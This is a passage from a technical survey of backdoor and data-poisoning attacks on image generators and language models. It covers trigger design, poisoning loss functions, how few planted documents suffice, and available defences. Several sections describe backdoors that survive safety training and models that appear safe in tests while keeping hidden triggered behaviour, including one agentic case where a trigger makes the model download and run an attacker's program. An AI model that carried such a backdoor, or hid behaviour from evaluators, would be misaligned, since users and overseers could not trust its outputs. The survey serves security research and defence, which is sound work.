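The share of false examples within the caption is again a better guide to what the attacker needs. By the same estimate, false examples make up about 9% of the pictures captioned as garbage trucks at a poison rate of 1%, a third at 5% and half at 10%. The attacker therefore has to corrupt a large part of one caption's examples to get wrong objects reliably. If the share within the caption is what matters, this may take very few pictures for a rare subject. In a million-picture dataset with only 100 real pictures of garbage trucks, adding 50 false ones would make them a third of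 the examples.

Pan and colleagues also tried the attack with correct captions. The objects in the generated pictures matched the prompt, but the stamp was again more common in these pictures than in the training data. Lu and colleagues later used correctly labelled pictures in a similar way to pass a trigger on to a classifier.

### Using the poisoned generator for defence

Trigger amplification can help the owner of a suspicious dataset. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors of poisoned pictures, first on the training set and then on an equal number of pictures from a generator trained on that set. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a poisoned picture a higher suspicion score than a clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

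The detectors did better on the generated pictures in all 54 comparisons across datasets, stamps and poison rates, with gains from 0.001 to 0.252. The largest gain was for a detector called Cognitive Distillation, which improved from an almost useless 0.551 to 0.803. Checking generated pictures requires training a generator first, and it shows the owner that the dataset is poisoned but not which original files are responsible.

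The second defence uses the generated pictures as a replacement dataset for training a classifier. At a low poison rate, most stamped outputs show the object in the caption, so they no longer teach the classifier a false label. These are the results at a poison rate of 1%, including a third trigger, WaNet, which slightly warps the picture:

| Pictures and trigger | Attack success: original data | Attack success: generated data | Accuracy: original data | Accuracy: generated data |
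|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first stamp | 87.1% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet, second stamp | 64.6% | 1.4% | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 95.7% | 1.7% | 98.9% | 92.5% |
| Caltech, first stamp | 95.5% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 90.7% |
| Caltech, second stamp | 83.0% | 47.7% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Caltech, WaNet | 90.0% | 29.6% | 99.8% | 90.8% |

On the Caltech pictures, the success rate drops below 2% at this poison rate for only one of the three triggers, although the paper's text states the result without this qualification. The defence also lowers accuracy on these pictures by about nine percentage points. At a poison rate of 5%, the first stamp still fooled the ImageNet classifier 55.6% of the time, and an owner usually does not know the poison rate in advance.

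Pan and colleagues also tested a diffusion model as a classifier. It adds noise to a picture, tries to remove the noise using each possible caption in turn, and picks the caption that gives the smallest error. It was harder to fool than a standard classifier trained on the same poisoned data.

### Poisoned copies

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, which raises copyright and privacy problems. Pan and colleagues found that poisoning can make this copying worse. They put the stamp either on random pictures or on pictures that had near-copies in the dataset. They then used a copy-detection program to find the training picture closest to each output.

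With random poisoning, the highest similarity scores were below about 0.3, a level at which the pictures already looked strikingly alike. When the attack targeted the duplicated pictures, the scores rose well above that, and the model produced more wrong objects. This gives attackers a reason to target duplicates, and removing them before training would probably take away this advantage.

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes another attack, SilentBadDiffusion, which makes a model reproduce a copyrighted picture that never appears whole in the training set. The attack spreads parts of the picture across many training examples, and the trained model puts them back together when it receives the right prompt.

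### Attacks with no secret trigger

The corrupted garbage trucks show how poisoning can affect an ordinary prompt. In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues deliberately spoil a model's response to one chosen concept. They suggest that picture owners could use such attacks to encourage companies to license training data instead of taking it. The damage must be noticeable to serve that purpose, whereas a backdoor attacker tries to hide it.

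*Silent Branding Attack* also poisons only the data and has no text trigger, but its attacker wants the outputs to look good. The poisoned model puts a particular logo into varied, high-quality pictures, where it seems to belong. A company could get free advertising this way.

Both attacks are borderline cases of Trojan triggers because they have a target output but no hidden condition that triggers it. Ordinary prompts can therefore reveal them. Testers would see the damage from *Nightshade* if they generated enough pictures of the targeted concept. The logos are harder to catch, since a tester might see one on a cup or a shirt and not find it suspicious, and FID is unlikely to change much if the pictures are otherwise normal.

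### A hidden character in the prompt

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) presents BadT2I, an attack triggered by an invisible character in the prompt. The user sees a normal sentence, but the model's text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, also encodes the extra character.

The attack has three versions. The pixel version puts a fixed patch in the top left corner of the picture. The object version replaces one thing with another, such as a dog with a cat, and the style version turns the picture into, for example, a watercolour. All three fine-tune the denoiser of a finished Stable Diffusion model with a loss of the form

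$$L = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{trig}}) - \tau\big\|^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

where $c_{\text{trig}}$ is a caption with the trigger, $c$ is a normal caption, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the prediction of a frozen copy of the clean model. The second term keeps the model close to that copy on normal captions. Zhai and colleagues give the two terms equal weight ($\lambda = 0.5$).

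The value $\tau$ is the prediction that the attacker wants. For the pixel version, it is the noise added to a picture that contains the patch. For the object version, it is the frozen copy's prediction for the original caption. If a training picture has the caption "a cat on a sofa", the attacker changes this to "a dog on a sofa", adds the trigger, and trains the model to make the prediction that the frozen copy makes for "a cat on a sofa". For the style version, $\tau$ is the frozen copy's prediction for the caption with a phrase such as "watercolor painting" added.

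Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier for each version to decide whether the attack had worked:

| Version | Target | Success rate | FID on normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | – | – | 12.97 |
| Pixel | Landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Pixel | Smiling face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Pixel | Letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object | Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object | Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
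| Style | Black-and-white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Style | Watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Style | Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

The patch was the most reliable target and the quickest to learn, taking 2,000 training steps compared with 8,000 for the others. The object version generalized beyond a swap of two words. When the team asked for a puppy with the trigger present, the model drew a kitten, although "puppy" had not appeared in the backdoor training.

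A phrase made of ordinary words was harder to use as the trigger. After plain training with "I love diffusion", the model produced the patch even when the prompt contained only part of the phrase. Zhai and colleagues fixed this by adding captions to the normal examples that contained parts of the phrase, or the whole phrase in the wrong place. These captions serve the same purpose as the negative pairs in the traffic-light attack. The final backdoor worked only when the complete phrase was at the beginning of the prompt.

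### How much of BadT2I is data poisoning

Despite the paper's title, Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training. Someone who can only alter the data cannot make the victim's code use a frozen copy. The pixel version is a partial exception because its first term is the ordinary diffusion loss, which an attacker could produce just by adding patched pictures whose captions contain the trigger.

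Zhai and colleagues ran this plain version at several poison rates for comparison. More poisoned examples made the patch more accurate, so the data alone did teach the hidden task. But the full method always copied the patch more closely and had a better FID on normal prompts. They do not report a data-only version of the object attack. For that attack they used only 250 pictures of each object, and they used the frozen copy to keep the model from overfitting.

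The backdoor also survived ordinary fine-tuning. After 10,000 further steps on clean data, the mean squared error of the patch was still only 0.068. Adding the trigger to the start of captions for normal pictures removed the backdoor quickly, while adding the trigger at random positions weakened the backdoor more slowly. A defender would have to know both the trigger and its position to use the faster method.

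### A poisoned text encoder

Struppek and colleagues retrain the text encoder and leave the denoiser unchanged. Stable Diffusion and other systems use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The attacker adds a backdoor to this encoder and offers the altered version for download, perhaps from a web address that resembles the original.

The trigger can be a letter that looks like another, such as a Cyrillic "о" in place of a Latin "o". The backdoored encoder learns to give a prompt containing this letter the same numbers that a clean encoder gives the attacker's prompt, for example "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". A second term in the training loss keeps its output for other prompts close to that of the clean encoder. The denoiser works normally, but it receives a description of Rick Astley when the user has asked for a boat on a lake. In a milder version,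 the trigger changes only one attribute, such as the style of the picture or a person's hair.

The attacker runs this training on sentences alone, so it is not poisoning through captioned pictures. Struppek and colleagues added one backdoor in about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. They put up to 32 in the same encoder, each with its own trigger character, and the pictures still followed the attacker's prompts. As the number of whole-prompt backdoors grew, the measured strength of each one fell, while the FID on normal prompts improved slightly. Parts of the user's request sometimes remained in the picture, and the team had trouble changing the appearance of celebrities.

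Struppek and colleagues report an FID of 17.05 for clean Stable Diffusion v1.4, while Zhai and colleagues report 12.97 for the same model. Both used 10,000 captions from the same collection of photographs. FID evidently depends so much on how it is measured that comparing the damage from different attacks requires scores from the same paper.

Newer generators combine several text encoders. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) attacked Stable Diffusion 3, which has three, and tried retraining every possible combination of them. A small set was often enough, though which set depended on whether the attacker wanted to change the whole prompt, an object, the style or an action. They trained small add-on modules for the chosen encoders, which kept the number of trained parameters below 0.2% of the encoders' total.

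EvilEdit (2024) edits the model's weights without any training. It directly calculates new cross-attention weights that make the model treat the trigger like the target, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Awakening the Hydra*. The EvilEdit paper's title gives the time needed as one second. Searching the training data can't detect this attack.

### Side effects on prompts without the trigger

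To support their claim that a backdoored model works normally without the trigger, attackers usually report an average score over thousands of general prompts. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, instead looked at prompts close in meaning to the attacker's target. They used the encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues to make a trigger produce black-and-white photographs. The backdoored model then sometimes failed to produce this style when a user asked for it without the trigger. For example, "A black and white photo of a cat" came out in colour.

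To measure such damage inside the encoder, Chen and Zhu define a drift score for a prompt $x$:

$$D(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

The functions $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{bd}}$ give the clean and backdoored encoders' vectors for the prompt, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The team compared 120 prompts that asked for a black-and-white picture with 120 neutral prompts for the same subjects. The average drift was 9.43 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 when the target was blurry photographs and 1.50 when it was dogs.

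The pictures also got worse. Chen and Zhu used a clean copy of CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt. With the black-and-white backdoor, scores for some related prompts fell by 0.10 points, about a third of the usual score, while scores for neutral prompts hardly changed. The difference between the groups was statistically significant ($t = -3.61$), but with 120 prompts in each group, this corresponds to an average difference of only about half a standard deviation. The loss of a third therefore describes the worst cases, not the typical one.

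General tests miss this damage because they average scores over many prompts, just as an average PSNR misses one recoloured traffic light. If one prompt in a hundred asks for a black-and-white picture and each of those pictures scores 0.10 points lower, the overall average falls by 0.001.

Chen and Zhu explain the effect as a local distortion. Write the change in the encoder's output as $\Delta f(x) = f_{\text{bd}}(x) - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$. Near the target prompt $x_0$, this is approximately

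$$\Delta f(x_0 + \delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small change in meaning and $J$ is a matrix that describes how quickly the distortion changes around the target. Training holds the target itself almost in place, so the first term is small. But it also pulls the triggered prompts towards the target, which distorts the area around it and makes $J$ large. The measurements fit this account. Near the target style, small changes in wording altered the drift more than they did elsewhere, and the drift was mostly in a few directions.

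The evidence for objects is much weaker. With dogs as the target, the picture scores for related and neutral prompts did not differ significantly ($p = 0.83$). Chen and Zhu's figures also do not support their claim that the worst cases still show severe failures. At the 5% mark, where only one prompt in twenty does worse, the loss was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for neutral ones. At the 1% mark, the neutral prompts did slightly worse.

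The side effects also depend on the method of attack. When Chen and Zhu created a backdoor by training only the numbers for one new word and leaving the rest of the encoder unchanged, prompts without that word worked almost as well as before. The side effects therefore seem to come from retraining the whole encoder, which a backdoor doesn't require.

In the only test on poisoned data, which was small, Chen and Zhu made their own version of *Nightshade* with 100 mislabelled pet photographs, using "dog" as the poisoned word and cats as the target. Pictures generated from prompts about cats then matched those prompts less well, which suggests that data poisoning can also damage related concepts. Chen and Zhu did not test backdoors in the denoiser, so the finding that BadT2I leaves normal use unharmed rests on FID scores over general captions, which could easily miss worse results for requests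 for watercolours or cats.

### From a fixed character to a meaning

A defender can search for a fixed character or word by trying many candidates, so newer attacks use triggers that depend on the rest of the prompt. Wang and colleagues combine a rare word with a particular concept, so the word might turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign but have no effect on a prompt about something else. They report a success rate of about 95% with 500 such combinations from eight attackers who alter the model one after another. Backdoors added without coordination tend to weaken each other and spoil the pictures, so their method searches for words that do not interfere with one another and adds special training losses.

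In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a meaning made up of a subject, an action, an object and a scene, and any wording that expresses all of it sets off the backdoor. The attacker plants the backdoor by editing the model's cross-attention weights, and trains on fragments of the sentence so that the model learns to ignore incomplete versions. The attack succeeded in every test, and T2IShield and two other detectors caught between 2% and 25.8% of the triggered prompts. A user who happens to express the same meaning will also set off the backdoor, so the attacker has to choose a meaning that few people would express.

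## Language models poisoned through planted documents

A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, when it predicts the next token across billions of tokens of text, much of it from the public web. Such text suits a data-only attacker even better than captioned pictures do, because each stretch of text is already an input and the token after it is the correct output. Someone who publishes a page with a trigger followed by the target output has therefore written a poisoned pair, and the developer's ordinary training code trains the model on it.

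The page still has to get into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) identify public discussion pages as a route, since people can post there without owning the website. They also developed a way to estimate how much of this text remains after a developer crawls the web and filters the results.

Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. For a large model, even a small percentage is more text than an attacker could plausibly plant.

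### 250 documents at four model sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough to poison models of different sizes. The UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran the study jointly. The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a given amount of computation. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number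 of poisoned documents, 72 in all.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the target output was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, gibberish is easy to measure and, unlike insecure code, can be tested for without further training.

The measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

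$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text becomes noticeably worse.

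With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. In Anthropic's graphs, it ended at about 240 for the smallest model and mostly between 400 and 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

These three counts show only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, but the training curves narrow the range. Perplexity began to rise sharply after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model, and 100 to 125 in the two largest. Larger models therefore needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest one, and possibly slightly fewer.

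### The same count as a shrinking share

A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As the training set grows, this becomes a much smaller share:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035%, or 1 token in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011%, or 1 in 95,000 |
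| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003%, or 1 in 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016%, or 1 in 619,000 |

If the largest model had needed the same share of poisoned documents as the smallest, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400. The 0.1% poison rate used in an earlier pretraining study would have required about 155,000.

The two-term loss for poisoned data may explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. When the trigger never occurs in clean text, the best output after it is the attacker's target at any poison rate. A lower rate only makes poisoned documents rarer. In a single pass through the data, the model trains on each of them once, however much clean text lies in between. On average, the smallest model encountered one every 48 million tokens, and the largest encountered one every billion tokens. The largest model evidently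 retained most of what it had learned about the trigger between poisoned documents, probably because almost nothing in the clean text contradicted it.

To examine this more closely, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. This time, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes before it updates its weights. The team suggests that the model needs a certain number of updates that include poison. The poison rates were far higher than those in the main experiment, so these results are weak evidence about very sparse poison.

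### Normal ability

The gibberish models' continuations kept a low perplexity without the trigger, which is the evidence that they otherwise behaved normally. For one of the Pythia models, Souly and colleagues instead used eight standard benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge, and its accuracy on each was within one percentage point of the clean model's. This model had trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, followed by 995 clean ones, so the result does not directly cover the 250-document attack.

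They also tested whether the Pythia models would respond to a similar trigger. At first the poisoned models sometimes did, but further training on clean data removed most of these false alarms. An attacker benefits from planting the poison early, because later training makes the backdoor more precise and harder to find by accident.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and often preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. The datasets used here are smaller than the pretraining data, and an attacker might reach them through a contractor who writes examples.

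Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They summarise the Llama results with a fitted formula:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The count therefore grows, but extremely slowly.

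They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula fitted to these runs gives only 32 to 37, perhaps because the paper rounds its constants heavily. These formulas are therefore a better guide to the trend than to exact numbers.

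The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the team lowered the step size by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In the Llama experiment, they always included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger for each poisoned example. These refusals work like the negative pairs in the traffic-light attack. They increased only the harmless data independently, so the experiment does not show what would happen in a dataset with thousands of extra refusals.

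The fine-tuned Llama model lost some of its normal ability, but the poison did not cause the loss. On one set of easy science questions, accuracy was 95% before fine-tuning, 75% after poisoned fine-tuning and 50% after clean fine-tuning. The team attributes part of the drop to models writing out an answer when the test required a letter. The poisoned model also refused 39% of harmless questions that only sounded harmful, compared with 29% for the model fine-tuned on clean data and 6% for the original. With only 100 questions in each test, the difference between 39% and 29% could be due to chance.

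### Later tests of the count

Several later studies support a roughly constant number of poisoned examples for a given task, but the number varies widely between tasks. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer triggered requests with only the word "Sure", so a high rate of "Sure" did not mean the model had given harmful help.

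*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied small add-on modules that adapt a model to a new task. A backdoor worked reliably from 23 poisoned examples on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 15 or fewer on one with 7 billion. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed as the number of poisoned examples increased.

A more complicated hidden task needed far more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to make a hidden call to an outside tool, and varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 runs. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The share of poisoned data had no consistent effect on whether the model learned the backdoor,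 but when poisoned data outnumbered clean data, the backdoor no longer reliably stayed inactive without its trigger.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows more directly that the number of poisoned examples is not enough to predict success. The trigger was the user name Michael, and the target output was an answer in German. Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, but adding clean examples made the backdoor work. Even with twenty times as much poisoned data, the success rate without clean examples was at most 4%. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, success peaked at 58.7% with 9,000 poisoned examples (30%) and fell to zero when all 30,000 were poisoned. This is inconsistent with a simple threshold, above which adding more poisoned examples would not make the attack fail.

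The success of an attack also depends on which examples are poisoned. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, attacked models that read and write code. They estimated how much the trigger in each candidate example contributed to the target behaviour, then poisoned the examples where it contributed most. They report higher success rates than with other selection methods, especially at the lowest poison rates, and no loss on clean tasks. Guo and colleagues had found a similar advantage when selecting images to poison super-resolution networks.

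### Which planted behaviours outlast later training

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor planted in web text has to survive post-training as well. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each on 100 billion tokens with a poison rate of 0.1%, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They planted four behaviours in separate models:

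| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Persisted, and revealed more than a handwritten attack on models with more than 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

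The planted preferences affect every user who asks about the subject, so they are not backdoors in the strict sense. The models did not comply with harmful requests, but they often produced broken text when the trigger was present. Post-training had stopped the attack from making the models comply without erasing the trigger's effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might have learned to give a coherent harmful answer.

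The gibberish attack persisted even at a poison rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. At a tenth of that rate, it was no longer clearly effective. These results fit those of Souly and colleagues, whose attack worked with 420,000 poisoned tokens and failed with 168,000.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to have backdoors that triggered harmful behaviour, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code, and then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safe in tests while keeping the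 backdoor. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors persisted best in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, as Zhang and colleagues point out. An outsider who publishes web pages has no access to that stage, so the paper does not establish that web text could plant such a backdoor.

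Backdoors were easier to remove in later tests on other models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then disabled it. Souly and colleagues reduced the success rate of their German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30% with about 100 corrective examples, and nearly eliminated the one in Pythia. These examples were German questions with English answers, so they directly opposed the hidden task. A developer who did not know the hidden task could not choose examples so well.

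Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. They also leave open whether complex behaviours would need more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that although 250 documents made these models produce gibberish, this does not prove that the same number could teach a much larger commercial model to steal data.

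### A planted command in a software agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both open questions with a more harmful hidden task. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The hidden task was to issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The attacker could only add documents to the pretraining text, and all later training was clean.

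The poison consisted of either sample conversations in which an assistant gives the command or ordinary-looking documents, such as manuals and forum answers, that state the link between trigger and command as fact. The documents worked much better. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way, but do not correct a false belief about which command a situation requires.

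A test prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the command. With factual documents at a poison rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter agent gave the command on 92.7% of prompts that mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. In single attempts, the rates were 50.9% for the file path and 1.8% for the rare string. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and almost never gave the command without a trigger.

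The difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may not come from the triggers alone. The prompts with file paths were setup requests, and the published example asks for a remote setup script. For the rare string, the team removed tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. Their checks without a trigger used general command-line tasks and the rare-string tasks, but no setup requests with a different path, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the company's name and how much from asking for something that would naturally involve downloading a program.

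Smaller amounts of poison worked poorly. The table shows how often the finished agents gave the command in at least one of 32 attempts, with a single training run for each row except the last:

| Parameters | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
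| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| All three sizes (five runs) | Either | 250 | At most 0.0003% | 0% |

The result for 250 documents does not directly contradict Souly and colleagues, because these documents were only about 200 tokens long, against 1,680 in the earlier study. The closer match by amount of text is 2,500 documents, which had almost no effect. Making a model produce a harmful command after post-training therefore seems to take much more poison than making it produce gibberish straight after pretraining. The exact amount is uncertain because repeated runs differed greatly. With file paths as the trigger and a poison rate of 0.1%, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended between 24.4% and 83.5%.

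Hu and colleagues also write that Souly and colleagues showed backdoors surviving fine-tuning and preference training, but Souly and colleagues explicitly do not claim this. The evidence that a harmful action survives comes from Hu and colleagues' own result at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about half a million documents. At that rate, the attack succeeded more often in larger models, but their largest model was smaller than the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models in Souly and colleagues' study.

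### Count and share in image models

The argument for a constant count does not depend on the data being text, so something similar might hold for image generators. The image experiments in earlier sections mostly varied the poison rate in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and the share of poisoned images rose together, and it is impossible to tell which one mattered.

One difference is that image models often pass over their training set many times. If $k$ of the $n$ examples are poisoned and training processes $T$ examples in total, counting repeats, the model sees poison about

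$$k \times \frac{T}{n}$$

times. In a single pass, $T = n$ and the model sees exactly $k$ poisoned examples, as in the pretraining experiments. Now suppose a developer always processes 10 million images and the attacker has poisoned 250. With a dataset of 1 million images, the model sees poison 2,500 times. With 10 million, it sees poison only 250 times. A larger dataset would then weaken the attack unless the developer also trained for longer.

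Whether extra clean pictures weaken an attack also depends on the trigger. They should do little against a trigger that almost never occurs in them, such as an invisible character in a caption. They can weaken an attack that has no secret trigger, such as the one on garbage trucks, if they include more correctly captioned pictures of the target.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a theory, not specific to language, based on a single artificial neuron trained on simple random data. If the neuron cannot learn new features, the trigger strength needed for the attack grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the data. If it can learn them, the strength needed grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. When the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger therefore has to be 100 times as strong in the first case and 10 times as strong in the second. The paper presents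 this as an explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in large models, but the explanation is only partial, because in the formula a trigger of fixed strength still stops working if the share becomes small enough.

Planting many pictures may be cheap. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, for roughly $60. That share is about 40,000 pictures, or 160 times the number of documents that produced gibberish in the language models.

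## Defences that check or alter the training data

A developer who trains on outside data can try to find and delete the poisoned examples, or alter all the examples to weaken the poison. Both approaches require access to the training data, so they don't protect against an attacker who publishes a finished model.

### Filters built for classifiers

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes dataset filtering as a dominant defence used before training. These filters often run each example through a neural network and look for unusual internal activity.

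Activation clustering works for classifiers because a poisoned example's false label contradicts its picture. Suppose an attacker stamps some images of a 1 and labels them as 5. The network recognises real 5s by their shape and the stamped 1s by the stamp, so its last hidden layer tends to separate them. Activation clustering records this layer's output for every example and sorts the results into two groups, one of which should contain the poison.

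A raindrop remover's training data has no labels for a poisoned pair to contradict, and the model processes a poisoned pair almost exactly like a clean one, except around the traffic light. Ding and colleagues tested activation clustering on their own poisoned pairs. They reduced the data with independent component analysis, which re-expresses many measurements as a few statistically independent signals, and divided the pairs into two clusters. On average, each cluster contained half of the poisoned pairs, so deleting either cluster would have left about half of them in the data. Two methods of plotting the features also failed to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones.

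The internal features of these networks are also large. Ding and colleagues needed 40 gigabytes of memory for 800 pairs, or about 50 megabytes per pair, so a million pairs would take about 50 terabytes. By comparison, a classifier's last hidden layer might have 512 values, which take up about 2 kilobytes per example.

Other defences for classifiers have similar problems. The survey describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates examples with a low loss early in training because they are likely to be poisoned. In a restoration network, the loss is an average over the whole picture, so a traffic light that covers a thousandth of the picture would have little effect on the loss. Another approach uses a generative model to repair the training images and remove possible triggers. On a denoiser's training set, this could also remove the noise the network has to learn from.

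### Training on random crops

Ding and colleagues propose training on small crops taken at random positions in each picture. A restoration network can learn from crops because it mostly learns how to change local appearance rather than what the whole scene means. The attacker must place the trigger close to the traffic light so that both appear in the same crop, and an inspector is more likely to notice them there. Taking most crops from near the centre also makes the borders less useful for hiding edits.

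For example, if the pictures are 500 pixels wide and high and the crops are 200, a crop can start at about 300 positions in each direction. If the trigger and the light fit into a 60-pixel square near the centre, about 140 of those positions in each direction include both, so 22% of crops contain the pair. The chance falls to 0.4% if they need a 180-pixel square, and to zero if they are more than 200 pixels apart.

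Cropping could also make the backdoor less selective. Some crops from positive pairs contain the light but not the trigger, so they teach the network to turn a red light green even when the trigger is absent, which contradicts the negative pairs. The network might then change some lights in ordinary tests, where a developer could notice the problem.

Ding and colleagues give no figures for this defence, and they admit that it does not fully prevent the attack. In preliminary tests, they could still add hidden tasks to some models without much poisoned data. Cropping should also do little against an attack with no trigger, or against a faint pattern that covers the whole image and so appears in every crop.

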